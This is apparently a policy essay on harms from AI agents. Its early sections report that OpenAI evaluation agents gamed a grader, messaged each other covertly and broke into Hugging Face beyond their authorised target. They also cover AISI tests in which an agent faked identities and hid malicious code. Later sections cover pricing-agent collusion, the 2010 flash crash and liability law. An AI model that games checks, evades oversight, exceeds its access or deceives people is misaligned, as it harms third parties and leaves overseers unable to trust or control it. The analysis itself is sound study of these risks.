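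Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and METR reports that ExploitGym's creators estimated that roughly 30–40% were impossible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once and meant to keep them from communicating. But about 1,200 found that they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved. About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face. METR estimates that some 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public.

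The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the tasks. But they had inferred from the ExploitGym paper that an automatic grader would read the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents therefore worked for days to get round the grader they expected. As METR understands it, OpenAI had set up no such check, so the calculated flags would have passed.

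According to METR, the agents turned to Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. METR used AI software to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined when the attack was growing fastest. The main motive was to understand or reach the grader for about 60 of them, and to find solutions or records of other attempts for about 30. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail. OpenAI's report says more simply that the agents tried to cheat by finding the solutions online. On either account, the agents were trying to pass without doing the task as OpenAI intended.

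The agents harmed several parties that had nothing to do with the test, and Hugging Face suffered most of the damage. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents used login details left exposed on the internet and flaws in Hugging Face's software to gain administrator-level control over parts of its systems. They read private data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over a computing environment rented by a customer of a second company and used the account of a customer of a third.

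Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace its credentials, though DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the company found no sign of changes to public models or datasets. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face told law enforcement about the break-in before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI did not benefit either. It wanted to measure skill at a particular kind of attack, and passing the test by cheating would not show that skill. The agents also broke into OpenAI's own research systems.

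### What the training had rewarded

OpenAI classes the agents' behaviour as reward hacking, which means earning a reward without completing the task as intended. It then searched past training for the origins of this behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent exploited a weakness in the set-up, copied the original and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the site offered no way to set one. The agent gained full control of the machine, changed the time directly and was also rewarded.

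Such rewards make similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and that in one run, agents increasingly probed systems they had no permission to access. During the test, agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use the message board.

These findings fit the idea that stronger optimisation widens the gap between an agent's score and its intended purpose, but they are not a clean test of it. An agent that runs longer also has more time to come across a message board by chance. The figures on training come from OpenAI's own retrospective review, and METR did not investigate how training produced the behaviour. In El and Zou's experiments, the training method that led to more wins sometimes produced less deception than the other method.

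The agents also did things that chasing a score does not explain. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results might help the others. METR found that agents called this altruistic in their reasoning. OpenAI believes the improvised messaging grew out of training in which agents benefited from working together, so the developer may have reinforced a habit of cooperation that also extended beyond its intended purpose. Cooperation made the attack much larger, but the agents were still working together to cheat the grader.

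### The AI Security Institute's tests

In a second case, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran seven models through a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks, 122 times in all. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, says that in 10 of those runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

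In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure one of the project's maintainers to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found that no real-world harm resulted. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Schneier (2026) calls this sort of conduct "genie behavior".

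Mythos 5 made 43 of the 122 runs and went out of bounds in nine, or about one in five. This rate does not show how often it would do so in ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It also had not told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. The 19 actions were not independent, because most belonged to one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

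AISI also can't say when, or how fully, the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. If the agent believed the maintainer was a character in the exercise, it would still be dangerous, but part of its mistake would be factual.

### Were these failures of supervision?

A more ordinary explanation for both incidents could be that the testers set impossible tasks, left openings in the environment and did not watch closely enough. There is plenty of evidence for this. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' traffic crashed the software store, and investigators found that someone had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew of and resumed testing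 on 7 July, one day before agents set up the board they used in the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. AISI admits that nobody was monitoring its evaluation in real time.

OpenAI also reran the test with the software and standing instructions that its customers' agents normally get. In these preliminary experiments, the tendency to break into other systems could fall by more than 99%. On this evidence, the incident is a poor guide to how the agents people use at work behave, because the original test lacked those safeguards.

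Poor supervision explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. They had a clear rule about which weakness to use, and METR found that many of them acknowledged the attack was out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." AISI found that agents misbehaved even in some runs where they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge as intended. An agent that shared OpenAI's purpose would have reported that its task was impossible and stopped, even with the same openings in the environment. METR searched the records and found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human about the misconduct, but none in which it did so.

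An agent can cause harm without malice. Hugging Face had to repair its systems after the attack, although Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's analysis of it, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

The hundredfold fall gives only limited support to the supervision argument, because OpenAI's standing instructions tell agents to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. They therefore change what an agent tries to do as well as how closely anyone watches it. The result suggests that stating the goal better can help a great deal, though it may not help enough when there are many agents. If 700 attackers became seven, that could still be too many, since a single agent found the working logins and then the first way into Hugging Face's systems. This arithmetic is rough, because seven agents might not have encouraged one another as 700 did.

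Both explanations are therefore partly right, and they call for different fixes by different parties. OpenAI both trained the models and ran the test, so it could have corrected either fault. AISI could restrict internet access and fix its prompts, but only Anthropic could retrain Mythos 5.

Tighter boundaries would not help the benefits office. Rejecting claims is part of its agent's job, so the agent never leaves the system it works in or uses a login it should not have. The office could discover the problem only by having someone reread a sample of the rejected claims, including some that nobody appealed.

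## When agents together produce a harmful outcome

The benefits office could fix its problem by correcting one agent's score. That doesn't work when every agent has a sensible goal and pursues it competently, and the harm comes from how the agents react to one another. The best-studied case is algorithmic collusion, in which pricing algorithms hold prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. For example, two sellers may each tell an agent to maximise profit, and each agent may learn that its rival responds to price cuts with cuts of its own. Both agents then keep prices high, and customers pay more.

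### Why two sellers might keep prices high

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road, and an agent at each sets the price once a week. If both charge the competitive price, at which neither could gain that week by changing its own price alone, each earns £6,000. If both charge a high price, each earns £10,000. If one undercuts the other's high price, it earns £15,000.

In a single week, undercutting pays. But suppose that the rival responds by charging the competitive price from then on. The agent that undercut gains £5,000 once and loses £4,000 in every later week. Whether that is a good bargain depends on its patience, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives today's value of a pound earned next week. In thousands of pounds, the two plans are worth:

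- keeping the price high: 10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ)
- undercutting: 15 + 6δ + 6δ² + … = 15 + 6δ/(1 − δ)

Keeping the price high is at least as good when 10 ≥ 15(1 − δ) + 6δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 5/9, or about 0.56. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, state the general condition, which both sellers must meet:

patience ≥ (undercutting profit − collusive profit) / (undercutting profit − competitive profit)

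The numerator is the one-off gain from undercutting, here 15 − 10 = 5. The denominator is the drop in weekly earnings from undercutting to punishment, here 15 − 6 = 9. Punishment deters less when stations still earn well at the competitive price. If each station earned £9,000 at that price, the threshold would rise to 5/6, because a price war would cost so little.

A seller must also notice that its rival has cut its price. If it notices a cut only with probability ρ, the threshold in this example becomes 5/(5 + 4ρ), which is 0.56 when it notices every cut and 0.71 when it notices half of them. Petrol stations display their prices to every passing driver, so they can hardly cut them in secret.

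None of this requires the agents to exchange a message. But the condition shows only that high prices can last. Two agents that always charged the competitive price would also have no reason to change. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, stress that the theory cannot predict which outcome a particular pair of algorithms will reach. To find out, researchers have to run the algorithms or study markets that use them.

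### Learning algorithms and petrol stations

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates markets in which sellers set prices using a simple technique called Q-learning. Each seller keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from each possible price, given the prices in recent rounds. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries one at random, and updates the table based on the profit it makes. It starts with no knowledge of the market and cannot communicate with its rival.

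The sellers consistently learned to charge well above the competitive price and somewhat below the monopoly price (the price a single owner of both firms would choose). When one seller undercut the other, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices. The effect weakened with more sellers, but it was still substantial with three or four.

The punishment matters because high prices alone do not prove collusion. Calvano and colleagues point to earlier work by Waltman and Kaymak, whose algorithms also kept prices up. The algorithms with no memory of past rounds could not punish a rival, yet they restricted output even more than the others. They had probably failed to find the most profitable strategy, and a firm would soon replace software like that.

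The main weakness of the result is that the sellers learned slowly. They needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning, although their prices began to rise much earlier. 300,000 rounds would take more than 800 years at one price change a day, or about seven months at one a minute. Q-learning may also be unusually prone to collusion. Bichler and colleagues tested seven other standard learning algorithms against one another in a market where every customer buys from the cheapest seller. After ten million rounds, prices were at the competitive level in 20 of the 21 pairings without the UCB algorithm and in five of the seven with it.

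Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied a real market, German petrol stations, after pricing software became widely available in 2017. According to Keppo and colleagues, margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted the software. Stations without a nearby rival gained nothing. If the software had merely been better at judging what drivers would pay, those stations should have gained too, so the pattern suggests that it weakened competition. However, the stations did not announce when they adopted the software, so the economists had to infer the date from abrupt changes in each station's pricing. The study also cannot show whether the programs learned to punish price cuts, as Calvano's did, or kept margins up in some other way.

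### LLM agents as sellers

An LLM agent is already trained when it enters a market, so it does not need years of practice. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two LLM agents into the market used by Calvano and colleagues. They told each agent in ordinary language to maximise long-run profit. After every round, each agent received both prices and its own sales. The agents had no information about how demand worked or whether the rival was software, and their instructions did not suggest retaliating or avoiding a price war.

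Prices quickly rose above the competitive level and stayed there. How far they rose depended on a few lines of the instructions. One version repeatedly told the agent to focus on long-run profit, while another mentioned that a lower price could sell more units. Both led to high prices, but the first brought the two firms close to a monopolist's profit. A shopkeeper could easily choose either wording without thinking about competition law.

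The agents often mentioned price wars in their written reasoning. To test whether this affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the market to an earlier point and replaced an agent's reasoning with a passage from another session that advised against starting a price war. The agent then set a substantially higher price than it had without the change. The main results also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model than those in the first experiments.

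Similar results appear when firms choose how much to produce and the market sets the price. Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) found in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* that LLM agents produced too little, which raised prices. The size of the effect is unclear, because the paper's summary gives the peak price as 200% above the competitive price, while its main text gives it as 200% of that price, a rise of only 100%.

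### Sellers that differ from one another

These experiments mostly paired identical agents, whereas real competitors have different goals, data and software. Keppo and colleagues varied such features one at a time. Their sellers ran on an open-source model from DeepSeek. Each unit cost $1 to supply, the competitive price for two sellers was $1.47, and the monopoly price was $1.92.

Two patient agents, instructed to use a δ of 0.95, settled at an average of $1.80 in all ten runs, 22% above the competitive price. Two agents that cared only about the current round charged $1.47. When a patient agent faced an impatient one, the average price was $1.62, 10% above the competitive price. The condition predicts at least the direction of this change, since the impatient seller has no reason to pass up a quick gain.

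Unequal data had an even larger effect, reducing the rise to 7%. In a typical run, the seller that could not see its rival's past prices stayed at $1.60 each time the rival tried to get it to charge more. The better-informed seller noticed this and settled at $1.55 to take some of the other's customers. This gives some support to restrictions on data-sharing between competitors, such as those in the US Department of Justice's settlement with RealPage over rent-setting software.

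Keppo and colleagues measured every price rise against $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers are added, so the results for larger markets need more care. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses the same demand formula and gives a competitive price of $1.33 for four sellers. The last two columns below apply that formula to each size of market.

| Number of sellers | Average price | Rise above $1.47 | Competitive price for that number | Rise above it |
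|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% |

Measured this way, four sellers kept prices up as well as two did, and three sellers reached the full monopoly price, which is also $2.00 by the formula. The claim that a few more competitors break up collusion therefore looks weaker than it does in the paper, although extra competitors did slow coordination. Two sellers took about 195 rounds to settle and four took 542, while five had not settled after 1,000.

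A newer model was also less sensitive to differences between sellers. Two patient GPT-5-mini agents charged 57% above the competitive price. This markup fell to 36% when the agents had unequal patience and 42% when they had unequal data, both well above the 22% that identical DeepSeek agents had reached. But the 57% markup put the price at $2.31, far above the monopoly price that would maximise a cartel's profit, so these sellers were giving up profit as well as overcharging customers.

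### Whether anyone punishes a price cut

In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (October 2026), Tran and Yu tested directly whether agents punish undercutting. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for a single round, and compared the rival's next price in the two versions. For example, suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and the test cuts one price to 1.63. If the rival then moves to 1.63 in the copy but stays at 1.81 in the original, it has matched the cut in full.

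Sellers may respond to a rival's price cut even without collusion. A seller that maximises only the current round's profit will cut its own price by roughly 30% to 45% of the rival's cut, since it would otherwise lose customers. Tran and Yu therefore counted a reaction as punishment only if it was clearly larger than this and undercutting was unprofitable. Q-learning sellers easily passed this test, cutting their prices by 1.3 times the rival's cut.

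Most LLM agents failed the test. Of nine pricing agents that had instructions but no special training, only GPT-5.2 punished a price cut, and it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. Many agents wrote about price wars or retaliation but never retaliated. Several seem to have charged high prices because they were picking numbers that looked like reasonable prices. When Tran and Yu multiplied all the money amounts by ten, which should make no difference to a good strategy, most of these agents changed their behaviour.

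Training could produce agents that kept prices high with or without punishing a rival's price cuts. Tran and Yu trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against a rival that always copied its last price. The model learned to keep its price high but not to respond to cuts. They trained another version against a rival that kept undercutting it, and that version learned to match cuts. When each version then faced a copy of itself, both pairs charged about twice their costs and made about one and a half times the competitive profit. Only the pair trained against the undercutting rival punished cuts enough to make them unprofitable, and it did so in four of nine training runs.

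This difference is not visible in the prices, but it affects how long the high prices are likely to last. If neither agent punishes price cuts, the high prices are vulnerable to the first competitor that tries a lower price and finds it profitable. In the meantime, customers overpay in both markets. The findings are also compatible with those of Fish and colleagues, since an agent may keep its price high to avoid a price war that its rival would never have started.

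The test would miss an agent that tolerates one low price but punishes several in a row. GPT-5.2 was the only advanced model that Tran and Yu tested at a high level of reasoning, and they did not repeat the test with GPT-4, the model used in the first LLM pricing studies. Their evidence gives reason to doubt that LLM sellers enforce high prices, but it is too limited to justify confidence that they don't.

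### Markets with several models

In another October 2026 paper, Lee tested what happens when competing firms buy their agents from different companies. He used the cheapest current models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek in markets of four sellers, with 20 runs of 200 rounds for each combination. The table shows the sellers' profit on a scale from competitive (0%) to monopoly (100%). The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05.

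| Sellers in the market | Share of the gap captured | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. The combination of Gemini and Claude captured more than either model did alone. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Both nearly stopped changing their prices after about 30 rounds, so the opening price had a lasting effect. The market with one of each model came close to competition. But there were only 20 runs per market, and even this result remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons on only one of Lee's two tests.

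The GPT market harmed sellers as well as customers. Its prices wandered above the monopoly level, so customers were slightly worse off than under a monopoly, and the sellers earned less than they would have by competing. In four of the 20 Gemini runs, all the sellers stayed at 3.00, the price they happened to post in the first round. Each earned less than half the competitive profit, and the agents described this as a stable cooperative arrangement. Nobody gained from these prices, so the sellers' greed cannot explain them.

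Where the sellers did profit, the one that raised the price usually gained least. In the market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. The six-cent difference won DeepSeek extra customers, and Gemini seldom cut its price in response. A court may therefore find that the firm that pushed the price up gained comparatively little, which is partly why blame is hard to divide among many parties.

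Bichler and colleagues found that how a firm sets up an agent can matter as much as the model. LLM agents that set a price every round, with the full record of both sellers' prices, could keep prices high. Agents that saw only a summary of their own profits and revised their plans every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price. The second setup also costs less to run because it calls the model less often. A regulator that inspected only the model and its instructions could therefore miss what determined the price.

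### From the laboratory to real markets

All these LLM sellers compete in markets where a formula replaces the customers. The same two to five firms sell nearly identical products at constant cost, and no new firm can enter when prices rise. Real customers may switch to another product, complain or postpone a purchase. In a real firm, a manager may also overrule the agent to win back customers or raise prices further. Experiments that leave this out can show that an agent can keep prices high, but not how often it would do so in real markets.

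The harm could be worse if shoppers use agents too. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites simulations by Affonso in which an online platform and its sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of shoppers' LLM agents. The sellers in the pricing experiments could not do this because their customers always followed the same formula.

Field evidence is still limited. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams and colleagues, which found that markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing. Collusion could explain this, but so could better demand forecasting or growing firms being the first to buy the software. Keppo and colleagues note that LLM pricing is too recent to have produced large-scale public data, although Delta Air Lines has said it sets some domestic fares with generative AI. The German study remains better evidence about real markets, although it concerns older software.

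There is good reason to worry about algorithmic pricing in markets with few sellers and visible prices, but the percentages from the LLM experiments should not be applied to any actual market. For example, a 22% rise in a simulation with two sellers is little help in predicting what an air passenger will pay.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Collusion develops over many rounds, as each agent learns how the others respond. Agents can also do harm within minutes if they all react to the same event in the same way. Suppose 100 hospitals each order 100 boxes of gloves a week, and one week the wholesaler can deliver only 90 to each. A slightly larger order would be a sensible precaution for any one hospital, but if every hospital's agent orders 20% more, total orders rise to 12,000 boxes while supply is 9,000. The agents then see a larger shortfall and order more again.

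The best-known case of this kind took place on the US financial markets on 6 May 2010. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published a joint report on it that September. Share prices had already fallen by about 4% on the day of the event because of worries about European debt. At 2:32 p.m., a large investment fund began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against further losses. E-mini contracts are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index.

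The fund used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This rule normally makes a large sale less disruptive, because the program sells more when the market is busy. But it works only if high volume means there are many willing buyers. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier one of similar size, in which the seller had also taken account of price and time, took more than five hours.

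High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. They avoid holding large positions, so they soon began to sell, and much of what they sold went to other high-frequency traders who also wanted to resell quickly. In one period of 14 seconds, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Passing the same contracts between programs raised trading volume without bringing in new buyers. The fund's program had a sales target of 9% of the contracts traded in the last minute, so the higher volume made it sell faster.

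Within minutes, share indices fell by another 5% to 6%. At 2:45, an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, after which their price began to recover.

The trouble had already spread to individual shares. Many trading firms had set their software to stop trading if prices moved unusually far, since such moves might indicate faulty data or expose the firm to large losses. So many stopped at once that some shares had hardly any buyers left. Sell orders were then matched with placeholder bids that nobody had expected to be used, and some shares of well-known companies sold for a cent. Others sold for $100,000. By about 3 p.m., most prices were back to normal. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level. Trades closer to the earlier level stood, including sales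 at half price.

The cause is still disputed. The SEC and CFTC said the sequence began with the fund's sale. CME Group, which runs the exchange where the contracts traded, objected that the sale made up less than 9% of trading while it lasted, and that the fund sold more than half of its contracts after prices had begun to recover. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, a form of market manipulation known as spoofing, and said that he had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing the following year. But he had also spoofed on many other days without a crash.

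These explanations can all be partly true. A large sale and false orders could both have pushed prices down in an unsettled market, and the reactions of other programs could have turned the fall into a collapse. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) found that as prices fell, the most active high-frequency traders kept to the pattern of trading that worked on ordinary days. Correcting any one firm's program might have made the crash smaller, but it is hard to name a program whose correction would certainly have prevented it.

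### LLM agents as traders

The programs of 2010 followed rules that people had written. Tran and Yu also tested LLM agents in a simulated financial market, where each trader privately knows what an asset is worth and decides how much to buy or sell. Large orders push the price against the trader, especially when few others are trading. A good trader therefore halves its order when trading by others halves.

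Models that answered without a separate reasoning step barely made this adjustment. Tran and Yu estimate that they would reduce an order by only about 2% to 21% if other trading halved. Because they followed nearly the same rule in quiet and busy markets, they looked highly competitive in the quiet ones and collusive in the busy ones. GPT-5.5, which did reason first, traded at about the competitive level in both. None of the LLM traders punished a rival for trading more aggressively unless Tran and Yu had told them to.

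Training copies of a model together could also make them settle on a poor rule. In one case, Qwen3-0.6B learned to order a quantity equal to the asset value given in its instructions. Every copy did this regardless of what the others did. In a busy market, this rule happened to earn as much as a cartel would.

An agent that hardly reduces its orders when other trading dries up is somewhat like the fund's program in 2010, which sold without regard to price. If many firms used the same model, they could all place oversized orders at the same moment. This is an inference, because Tran and Yu did not simulate a crash. They could not have done so with their main set-up, because its market maker, which takes the other side of every trade, always quotes a price by the same fixed rule. In 2010, many of the firms that normally do this job switched their software off.

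## The case for regulation and the case against it

Harm alone is not enough reason for a government to regulate, because regulation costs money and can make things worse. Other remedies may correct the harm, and people used them against careless firms and bad neighbours long before there were safety rules. The principal may fix its agent out of self-interest, the people affected may reach an agreement with the principal, customers may go elsewhere, or a victim may sue. Regulation is worth considering for harms that none of these would correct.

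### What self-interest corrects

A principal has good reason to fix an agent that costs it money, so self-interest is most effective at correcting agents that pursue goals nobody intended. A real firm would probably have overruled the Gemini sellers that kept charging a price so high that it hurt their own profits, and OpenAI had its own reasons to stop its agents from cheating.

But a principal weighs only its own loss. If a fault costs the principal £1,000 and outsiders £50,000, and the repair costs £5,000, the principal saves money by leaving the fault alone. The principal also can't repair a fault it hasn't noticed. The benefits office sees the number of closed claims rise and may think its agent is doing well.

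Self-interest does nothing about harm that pays, such as the courier's school route or prices that agents keep profitably high.

### Bargaining

The people harmed could pay the principal to stop. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will agree on the most valuable outcome, whoever holds the rights. In the courier example, the school road saves the firm £1 and does £3 of harm. If the firm has the right to use the road, the parents can offer it £2 to stay away, leaving each side £1 better off. If the parents have the right to keep the van out, the firm would have to offer them at least £3 for permission worth only £1 to it. The van takes the main road in both cases, and the right affects only who bears the cost.

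Negotiation could work for the hospital and the clinic, which could agree in an afternoon to share scarce gloves once the clinic knew who had bought them all. At the school, 200 parents would each lose 1.5p per trip, too little to justify the effort of negotiating, and a parent who refused to contribute would benefit as much as one who paid. On the two roads, 900 drivers would have to find and pay each driver who joined them.

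Coase knew that real bargaining is costly. He accepted that regulation could help when the harm affects many people, but warned that regulation also has costs and may do worse than leaving the harm alone.

Software could make bargaining easier, since a household's agent could negotiate small payments with a courier firm's agent all day. Somebody would still have to decide whether the firm had the right to use the school road or the parents had the right to keep it off. If the firm had the right, it could threaten to use the road just to be paid not to, and parents could still leave the paying to others.

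### Customers and reputation

Customers who are deceived by a seller can punish it by returning the goods or leaving a bad review. But pedestrians and job applicants harmed by an agent lack these remedies because they are not its customers, and its customers may gain from the harm. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, principals preferred agents with a record of dishonest reports.

Some people might still buy an agent that considers others. Fernandes, Santos and Lopes (2020), in *Norms for Beneficial A.I*, simulated this choice with 500 people who meet in pairs. Each person picks one of four actions, and their two choices determine what each gains or loses. People without an agent see distorted payoffs, while an agent sees the true ones and can predict what an unaided person will do. People occasionally compare their wealth with someone else's and tend to copy whoever is richer. Buying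 an agent requires wealth of at least 37, a quarter of the average in a world without agents.

The agents differ in whom they serve. A selfish agent maximises its owner's gain against an unaided person. A utilitarian agent maximises the total gain of both parties, even at its owner's expense. A "human-conscious" agent tracks what unaided people have earned from dealing with it and what they would have earned from dealing with another unaided person. If they are no worse off, it looks for actions that benefit its owner, and if they are worse off, it looks for actions that benefit them. A fourth type plays like an unaided person but sees the true payoffs.

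The table gives the average wealth in each case and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality where 0 means everyone has the same wealth.

| Agents on sale | Share with an agent | Wealth without an agent | Wealth with an agent | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 149 | – | 0.17 |
| All four types | 54%, all selfish | −104 | 370 | 0.88 |
| Selfish only | 25% | 31 | 510 | 0.70 |
| Human-conscious only | 40% | 172 | 168 | 0.15 |
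| Utilitarian only | 0% | 149 | – | 0.17 |
| Utilitarian, with everyone forced to use one | 100% | – | 378 | 0.08 |

When all four types of agent were on sale, selfish agents displaced the other three. Average wealth across the population was about 152, almost the same as without agents, so the owners' gains came largely from everyone else. Early buyers grew rich so quickly that other people could no longer afford an agent.

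Everyone would be far better off if everyone used a utilitarian agent. But nobody chooses one, because the owner bears the sacrifices it makes, while people without one still benefit. Fernandes and colleagues note that even in a fully utilitarian population, one person giving up the agent could lead the others to do the same.

When agents were made free of charge, nearly everyone acquired a selfish one. Inequality fell, but average wealth was only 150, because the agents no longer had people without agents to exploit and did not cooperate with one another.

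Fernandes and colleagues conclude that the law should allow only agents that benefit their owners without harming people who don't have one. They want developers to prove this in advance, in addition to regular checks. They would also consider banning agents from adopting their users' prejudices against other groups and from colluding with one another. For example, driverless cars might collude by agreeing to hit a conventional car if a crash were unavoidable.

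The simulation gives good reason to think that customers will not reward considerate agents if selfish ones bring them larger gains. However, its figures do not predict anything about real markets. The proposed rule would also be hard to apply, because a regulator would have to estimate both what everyone gains and what they would have gained from a human. In the simulation, the agent has exact figures for the first and can calculate the second.

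The model also assumes that people care only about their own wealth and that each encounter is a single choice with no later consequences. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that reputation might favour considerate agents if people refused to deal with the owners of selfish ones, but they did not simulate this. Reputation also requires people to know who is responsible for an agent. Waymo's name is on its cars, so an angry cyclist knows whom to complain about, but Hugging Face did not know at first whose agents had broken in.

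### Lawsuits compared with safety regulation

If the courier firm had to pay for the £3 of harm, the school road would cost it £7 and the main road £5, so its agent would choose the main road. The threat of a lawsuit can therefore align private cost with social cost without a regulator. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, examines when this threat is enough. He compares liability with safety regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

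Firms usually know more about their own activities than officials do. This favours liability, which lets firms choose their own precautions. The same argument applies to many agents, because officials start without the knowledge that the developer and deployer have. But when several agents cause harm together, no firm has this advantage. A seller cannot see how its rival's agent works, and during the flash crash of 6 May 2010 no trader could see what all the other programs were doing. The SEC and CFTC reconstructed the events afterwards from the records of many firms.

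A large developer could compensate the victims of most accidents, but a person who runs an agent on her own laptop could cause far more damage than she could pay for.

The chance of a lawsuit is often low. No court will hear a case about a delay of a few seconds, and the clinic may never learn who took the gloves. Even a serious intrusion can go undetected. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that some organisations never noticed when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into their systems during tests in 2026. An injurer that expects to escape half of all lawsuits will take only half the harm into account.

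Liability can cost less to run than regulation because courts act only after someone is hurt, whereas a regulator must inspect careful organisations as well as careless ones. Inspecting every shop and hospital that uses an agent would be very expensive. But many of them rely on models from a few developers. If a faulty model harms people at 10,000 of them, checking it at the developer could cost much less than 10,000 lawsuits.

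Liability should work well when a robotaxi hits a pedestrian, since the victim knows whom to sue and the owner can pay, but badly for delays spread over a whole city or damage by an untraceable agent. Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) finds that neither system is necessarily better and that using both is generally best. Regulation falls short because officials lack information, and liability because some injurers are never sued or cannot pay.

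### When the injurer cannot pay

Lawyers call a firm judgement-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court could award. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of causing harm of 100, and a precaution costing 2 would cut that chance to 1%. The precaution is worth taking for society because it lowers the expected harm from 5 to 1, a saving of 4.

A firm with assets of 100 or more that expects to pay for any harm reaches the same conclusion. A firm with assets of 10 can lose no more than 10, whatever the court awards. Its expected damages are 0.5 without the precaution and 0.1 with it. The firm would save 0.4 by spending 2, so it does not take the precaution.

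If the firm has assets of A, the precaution saves it 0.05A − 0.01A = 0.04A, which reaches 2 only when A is at least 50. So the firm must be able to pay for at least half the harm here before it acts responsibly, but it need not be able to pay for all of it.

This calculation assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for harm even if it was careful. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes reasonable precautions owes nothing. Taking the precaution then removes the firm's entire expected bill of 0.05A, so a firm with assets of 40 would take it. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) makes the general point that the shortage of care is less severe under negligence, because a firm that takes care avoids all liability. The firm with assets of 10 would not take the precaution under either rule.

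Such a firm may also run an agent that nobody should run. If the agent earns the firm 1 and its expected damages are only 0.5, the firm will run it, although the agent would cost society 3 even with the precaution. Shavell's example is a power company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Such a firm also has little reason to buy insurance, since much of the premium would cover losses it would never have to pay.

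A regulator could require the precaution before the agent starts work, regardless of the firm's assets. This is the clearest argument for regulating small deployers, and it also applies to the largest developers if an agent could do more damage than they could pay for. But the regulator has to choose a precaution that works.

### The case against regulation

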